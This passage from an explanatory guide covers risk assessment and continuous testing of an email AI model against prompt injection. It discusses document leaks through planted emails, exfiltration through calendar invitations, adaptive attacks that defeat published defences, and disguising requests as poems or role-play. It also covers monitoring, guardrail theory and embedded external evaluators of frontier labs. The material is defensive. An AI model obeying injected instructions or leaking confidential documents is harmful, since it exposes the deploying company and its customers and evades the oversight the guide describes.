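| Not included | Planted files as a separate route of attack, false statements to customers, harm to business partners, and a backdoor in the provider's model (unknown) |
| Review | After any leak, any change to the model, prompt, tools or permissions, or more than 80 detected attempts in 12 months; by 16 February 2027 in any case |

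The entry separates what the company measured from what it estimated, so a reader can see that half the inputs are not based on tests. It also lists the expected residual risk separately from the current risk, so the company can't claim the lower figure until a new exercise confirms it.

The review condition is 80 attempts because the improved assistant would exceed the tolerance at 84. A more cautious owner would set it lower, since the company won't detect every attempt.

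### How the entry reaches the board

The head of IT can decide about one assistant, but only the company's leaders can weigh its risk against the risk of a lawsuit or of losing a major customer. NIST is revising SP 800-221, its guide to this step, and the draft of 22 October is open for comment until 7 December. The draft, *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), describes how technology risk registers feed into an "enterprise risk profile", a prioritised list of the risks that matter most to the whole organisation.

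The draft applies directly to AI, as NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) lists "super intelligence" among the fields covered, alongside cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains. The draft aims to express technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with other risks when allocating money. It also recognises more than one way to quantify risk, so the email company could use FAIR for the assistant while another department keeps its grid.

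The current version describes the route in more detail. Managers first combine the registers from different systems and merge duplicates. Quinn and colleagues show how three entries about stolen documents, including one about merger plans, can become one. At the email company, a leak through the assistant and a theft using an employee's stolen password could both expose the acquisition plans. The board may need only one line for both risks, but managers should keep the separate estimates on file because the controls differ.

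Next, risk officers put the entries on a common scale and divide the impact into financial, reputational and mission effects. Dollar estimates are more useful than grades here because they can be added. If stolen passwords cost the company an average of $120,000 a year, the two routes together cost $300,000 a year. Leaders may then find the total too high even if each system is within its own tolerance. They may respond by moving budget or tightening the tolerance, or they may reluctantly raise it.

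The last step is choosing which risks to include in the profile. By then, the entry may read only "document theft: high", so the board can't see that the number of attempts was a guess. Quinn and colleagues want the raw information to remain available to any manager. It would also help to report the worst plausible single loss alongside the average, because the board has to consider risk capacity, the most the company could endure. A single loss of $2.1 million might threaten a company of 400 people even if an average loss of $180,000 a year doesn't.

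### What researchers have not solved

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts. It focuses on catastrophic misuse of AI, such as large cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on some risks of losing control of AI. Several of the problems it describes also apply to an email leak, though a leak is far less serious.

The first is that test results can't be used directly as inputs to a risk estimate. Developers design most evaluations to be repeatable and to allow comparisons between models, often under simplified conditions. A risk estimate has to account for attackers who adapt, varied settings and the behaviour of the people involved. Workshop participants wanted tests tailored to particular risk scenarios, and the company's tests come closer to this than a public benchmark does. Even so, the 6 per cent figure is based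 on the company's two testers and may not hold for criminals next year.

Most risk models also treat their inputs as independent, as The Open Group does in FAIR. Jackson and colleagues consider this assumption rarely justified. In the assistant's case, an attacker skilled enough to fool the model may also think of writing at night. Staff stopped only 3 of the 8 compromises outside office hours, and if all 50 attempts came then, the estimate would double to about 1.9 losses, or $375,000, a year. Modelling such links is laborious, since five inputs have 10 possible pairs and ten inputs have 45. Each link must also be estimated, and that estimate may be as uncertain as the problem it is meant to fix.

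Most models also describe a single moment, even though attackers and defenders keep reacting to each other. If word spread that the assistant leaks documents, the company could receive far more than 50 attempts. Jackson and colleagues consider FAIR the most mature attempt to quantify cyber risk, but its designers assumed human attackers with fairly stable habits.

Finally, there is little to check the estimates against. The catastrophes that concern Jackson and colleagues have not happened. Email leaks do happen, but the company would still need years to test its estimate. If the estimate of 0.9 losses a year is right, a year without a leak still has a 40 per cent chance. The company would need more than three such years to seriously doubt the estimate, and by then it would be using a different assistant. It would also wrongly count a year as leak-free if nobody noticed the leak.

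Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks in the meantime. Analysts can test individual parts of a model by experiment, find which inputs change the result most, and keep a list of assumptions with the evidence for each. The company can do all three with a spreadsheet.

### Do numbers this weak help or mislead?

Some of the workshop's participants doubted that detailed models are worth building on such poor data, because they can give "a false sense of accuracy". The Open Group, which promotes quantification, accepts part of this criticism and warns that an estimate with too narrow a range can make an analysis look more rigorous than it is. Estimates can also be manipulated. A manager who wanted to keep the assistant as it is could enter 20 attempts a year instead of 50. Nobody could prove the entry wrong, and the average loss would fall to $72,000, which is within the board's tolerance.

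The Open Group replies that every model is imperfect, but decisions about the future require some estimate, and people who avoid numbers make one anyway. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers a grid, because the company has to make the same guess about attempts to place the assistant in the "over 50%" row, but doesn't write it down. If someone enters a false figure of 20 attempts, a critic can see it and ask for the reasons. The company can make manipulation harder by having someone other than the system's owner set the number before anyone calculates the result.

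Another defence, from Jackson and colleagues, is that two models may give very different estimates of yearly damage and still show that the same measure would reduce it most. For the assistant, stopping 90 per cent of successful attacks would reduce damage more than halving the success rate, whether there are 5 attempts a year or 500, because the number of attempts multiplies both results equally.

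However, this defence fails for a control that changes the number of attempts, such as blocking a sender after one suspicious email. It also fails when the board compares the risk from the assistant with the risk from stolen laptops, because the frequency of thefts is a separate estimate with its own error.

How accurate the numbers need to be therefore depends on their use. Jackson and colleagues suggest that rough estimates may be enough to rank countermeasures, while deciding whether a risk is below a threshold may need cautious, upper-end figures. By that standard, the email company has enough evidence to choose its controls, but not enough to tell the board that the assistant will stay within the $100,000 tolerance, since even the improved version would lose $600,000 at 500 attempts a year.

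## Keeping the evaluation valid as the system and the attacks change

The email company's risk register already lists events that reopen the assessment, such as a leak or a change to the model. It should also include the addition of a new data source, which gives outsiders another place to plant instructions, and the publication of a new attack, which can make an old result outdated even if nothing at the company has changed.

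### Which tests to repeat

A full attack test takes two testers a week. If the company required one after every edit to the system prompt, people would soon start skipping it, so the company should repeat only the tests whose results could have changed. In the table, "saved attacks" are emails that worked in earlier tests.

| Event | Tests to repeat | Results that usually still hold |
|---|---|---|
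| New model release | Saved, published and new adaptive attacks; routine emails | Staged compromises; checks of fixed rules in the tools |
| Changed system prompt | Saved attacks and routine emails; new adaptive attacks if the change affects how the model treats email or uses tools | Staged compromises; checks of fixed rules in the tools |
| New tool or permission | The threat model, then adaptive attacks and staged compromises that use the new tool | Checks of rules in the unchanged tools |
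| New data source | The threat model, then planted files, access rules and the clean-up exercise | Staged compromises that begin with an outside email |
| Newly published attack | That attack, reworded for the assistant, in the 30 reserved scenarios | Everything else, unless the attack works |
| Leak or other incident | The attack that worked and variations on it; checks of the restored system; the estimate of attempts a year | Depends on the cause |
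| New monitoring software or night staff | Staged compromises | Attack success rates |

The results of the staged compromises remain valid when the model changes because the testers inserted the tool calls themselves. Of the 20 compromises, 14 were stopped, and that result depends on the mail server, the monitoring software and the staff.

Evaluators should review the threat model whenever the system gains a new tool or data source, before they run any tests. If the company added a calendar tool, an attacker could get information out through an invitation, as happened in one of Owiredu-Ashley's test runs. A program that searches only outgoing mail would miss that leak.

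### A model update that nobody announced

Suppose the provider replaces the assistant's model in December 2026 without telling its customers. The model name in the company's logs stays the same, so the company can't detect the change from the logs.

The company notices the change through a nightly check that sends each of the 30 emails from the adaptive test once to a copy of the assistant. Those emails had caused a leak in 6 per cent of attempts, so the check produces about two leaks a night on average. Then three nights pass without any. If the true rate were still 6 per cent, one night without a leak would happen up to 16 per cent of the time, but three in a row at most 0.4 per cent of the time. The staff ask the provider, which confirms the update.

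By then the assistant has handled about 9,000 outside emails on a model that nobody at the company has tested. Employees have been approving replies that draw on internal documents, which limits the damage. The company puts the assistant into its fallback mode, which has no tools, searches three days of logs for leaks, and starts the tests it runs for a new model release.

| Test | Old model | New model |
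|---|---|---|
| The 30 old adaptive emails, ten times each | 18 leaks in 300 | 0 leaks in 300 |
| 30 new adaptive emails, ten times each | Not run | 27 leaks in 300 |
| Routine emails with a usable draft | 47 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

When the testers adapted to the new model, they succeeded in 9 per cent of attempts, with a 95 per cent range of about 6.3 to 12.8 per cent. A manager who saw only the first row would wrongly think the update had solved the problem, because the testers had fitted the old emails to the old model.

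The new model may be no worse than the old one. If both had the same true rate, a difference at least this large would still occur about one time in six, and the testers' extra practice may also have raised the result. But the company can no longer use the 6 per cent figure. At 9 per cent and 50 attempts a year, the estimated loss without the planned changes rises from $180,000 to $270,000. If the changes still stop 90 per cent of compromises, the estimated loss with them is $90,000, just inside the board's tolerance of $100,000. That loss would now exceed the tolerance at 56 attempts a year instead of 84, so the head of IT has to lower the review condition of 80 detected attempts.

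The company should also renegotiate its contract to get a model name that always refers to the same release, notice of changes, and a few weeks in which the old and new releases are both available so that it can test the new one before switching.

### Vassilev's argument about guardrails

Apostol Vassilev, lead author of NIST's attack catalogue, argues that no fixed set of defences stops every malicious prompt. If one did, a company could test much less often. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Kurt Gödel's result that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true mathematical statement. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026 (Vassilev, 2026).

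Vassilev defines guardrails very broadly. They include filters on prompts and training of the model, but also approval procedures and restrictions on tools. The proof follows a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, which concerns the length of computer programs:

1. Take the set of prompts that a policy blocks. This set is infinite, because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by putting harmless text in front of it.
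2. Choose a number *n*. For each blocked prompt, consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
3. Suppose a checker could confirm every true statement of this kind. A programmer could then write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker confirms the statement for one prompt, and then outputs that prompt.
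4. This program is short. It needs a fixed amount of code plus the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits. If the fixed code took 50,000 bits and *n* were 1,000,000, the program would have about 50,020 bits. Yet it would output a prompt that supposedly no program of a million bits or fewer can output.

This is a contradiction, so no checker can confirm all the true statements. Vassilev concludes that any policy will fail to stop some adversarial prompts. NIST announced the result in June 2026, quoting Vassilev's claim that no finite collection of guardrails can be "universally robust".

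### Why the conclusion does not follow

The statements that the checker can't confirm are about how long a program must be to output a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful or gets past a filter. Earlier in the article, Vassilev gives "x is an adversarial prompt that Π deems unacceptable" as an example of something to check (Π is the policy), but the proof uses the statement about program length instead. Every prompt in the proof comes from the set that the policy blocks.

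The theorem holds even for a filter that blocks every prompt. The blocked set is infinite, so all four steps apply, and some blocked prompts have a minimum program length that no checker can confirm. Since no prompt gets past this filter, the theorem can't imply that every filter lets something through.

Useful systems can have limits that no prompt can overcome, though nobody would buy an assistant that blocks everything. For example, a help page that accepts only 50 approved questions can reject every other input. If the email assistant had no access to confidential documents, no prompt could make it send one.

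Vassilev also offers a version for real models, which accept only a limited amount of text. The proof splits into two cases. In one, every blocked prompt has a short program that outputs it, so the statement about program length is false for every blocked prompt. A checker that doesn't confirm a false statement is working correctly, but Vassilev counts this case as satisfying a theorem about truths that can't be confirmed. The other case repeats the argument above, so it has the same gap.

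To reach NIST's conclusion, a proof would have to define harmful prompts independently of the filter, then show that any filter that stops all of them also stops too many legitimate prompts for the system to be useful. This may be true, but Vassilev doesn't prove it.

### What NIST's advice rests on

NIST recommends constant red-teaming to find new attacks before criminals do, continuous updates to the guardrails, and preparation to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This is good advice because adaptive attacks got past most of the published defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, and because a language model receives instructions and untrusted text in the same sequence of tokens.

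Vassilev also gives examples of how ambiguous language can be. A request to show how people break bank encryption could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. Attackers can also hide a request in a poem, a role-play or a picture made of keyboard characters. Nobody can test every possible message. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ ten-word messages, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 30 trillion years.

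A proof that every finite set of guardrails fails would not show that updates help, even if it were valid, because it would also apply to the updated set. Vassilev's separate, more modest argument for updates is that prompts that beat the old guardrails may fail against the new ones, and the proof does not give attackers a way to find others. According to NIST, the goal is to make new attacks cost more to find than attackers can afford. The company can measure progress by recording how many hours its testers need to find an attack email that works. If that time rises from two hours to twenty, the updates are helping, but if it stays at two, they are only blocking old attacks without making new ones harder to find.

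To evaluate continuously, the email company might run the nightly check, spend two days each month on new adaptive attacks, and hold a staged-compromise exercise each quarter. Every guardrail update also changes the system, so the company has to rerun the routine emails to see whether the update blocks legitimate mail.

### A theorem about certifying safe programs

A newer result links what can't be proved much more closely to what is safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper must back every decision with evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

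A program might search for the solution to a puzzle and perform a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when the search never ends. A gatekeeper that could certify every safe program could therefore identify every computation that never ends, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem rules out. Violations are easier to confirm, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the forbidden action occurs. If the rule is instead that a program's output must not depend on a secret, the gatekeeper cannot always confirm either compliance or violation.

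A gatekeeper that rejects every program it can't certify never admits an unsafe one, but it is less useful because it also rejects safe programs that it can't certify. Even rejecting every program is consistent with the theorem. Some real systems accept this loss of usefulness. For example, the verifier for eBPF, a technology for running small programs inside an operating system's core, rejects any program it can't prove safe.

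A time limit makes the question answerable, because the gatekeeper can run the program for the whole period and watch. Pérez-Acle proves that an always-correct checker can't be much faster than this on every program, because a hostile program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts.

Such programs are rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 1.6 per cent of which were unsafe. Among the longest programs, with 24 instructions, an eight-step test wrongly cleared 30.2 per cent of the unsafe ones. A 128-step test missed no unsafe programs of any length. These rates come from random programs, so they can't be used to predict what an attacker or an AI agent would write.

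The email assistant doesn't write programs, so the theorem would apply to it directly only if the company gave it a tool for running code. Pérez-Acle's advice on writing requirements is still useful. A finite record can establish that a program called an audit log before it did anything else, but not that it "never" does something. When a requirement has to include "never", the company can enforce it while the system runs, for instance with a rule in the mail tool that checks each message before it is sent.

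### Reporting weaknesses to others

An attack that works on one company's assistant may work on another's, so outside reports of attacks are an important source of new tests. Ordinary software has an established system for identifying reported flaws, in which each CVE identifier refers to one flaw in a product. Suppliers, customers and security tools can use the identifier to refer to the same flaw.

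The CVE Program's 2024 rules define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A bug in the assistant's mail tool would easily fit this definition if the company sold the tool to others. The organisations that assign identifiers, many of them suppliers, can't reject a flaw just because the product uses AI or runs in the cloud. EchoLeak received an identifier although Microsoft had fixed it on its own servers.

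Many model behaviours fit these rules badly. The rules call for separate identifiers for flaws that a supplier can fix independently, but a model's tendency to follow hidden instructions has no clear boundaries, so thirty malicious emails that exploit it could count as thirty flaws or one. A supplier may also reduce the tendency without removing it, in which case no version is clearly "fixed". A model that gives dangerous medical advice may harm someone without affecting confidentiality, integrity or availability in the usual sense.

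Flaw reporting schemes for AI cover more of these cases. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes one with a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a way to send one report to every developer whose model may have the flaw. A useful report about the email assistant would include the model release, the prompt and tools, the full text of the malicious email, and the number of attempts and successes. Without the counts, a developer who tried the email once and saw nothing happen might close the report.

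Bug bounties pay for reports and attract people a company would never have hired. They can also cover behaviour outside the CVE definition. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of prohibited questions. But the sponsor decides what is in scope, and a lack of reports may only mean that few skilled people took part.

### What outside evaluators need

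Outsiders can also check a company's claims if the claims are specific enough to be proved wrong. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't usually make structured claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. The email company's claim of 18 leaks in 300 adaptive attempts is specific enough, but to check it an evaluator would need a copy of the assistant with the same model release, the 30 emails, and the logs of all 300 attempts, including the failed ones.

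Evaluators need more than access to the finished model to test some claims. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some serious risks arise while a company uses a model internally, before release, and that many depend on the monitoring and procedures around the model. In autumn 2026, two leading developers began to let evaluators work inside their companies. Their agreements mostly concern whether models act against their developers' intentions, but security evaluations raise the same practical problems.

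Anthropic first gave access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything that bears on safety, so it lets evaluators see the material and report their conclusions. It also expects evaluators to hold no equity in the company. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that six METR staff had received access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

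The terms differ considerably:

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | Anthropic has no veto but can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
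| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, their unedited reasoning and many past transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions; no results about models used only inside the company |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides any request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, will publish which requests OpenAI declined, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

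Conversations with employees are harder to arrange than access to files. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticised the narrow scope, the list of pre-approved employees and the lack of access to internal chat. Von Arx argued that employees tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list.

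Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't provide the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. The terms published so far justify this criticism. Unedited reasoning and past transcripts are still far better evidence than a developer's summary, because an evaluator can search them for failures that the developer's own tests missed.

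Giving evaluators greater access doesn't guarantee that readers will see the evidence. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to say so and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the redacted points, but they know which points those are. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of Apollo's agreement.

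The email company can put similar terms into a contract with an outside tester at little cost. The tester would get the copy, the logs and permission to interview the night staff, and could rerun any test. The company could remove passwords and customers' names from the report, but not the number of leaks. If the company refused a request for access, the tester would list the refusal beside the results.
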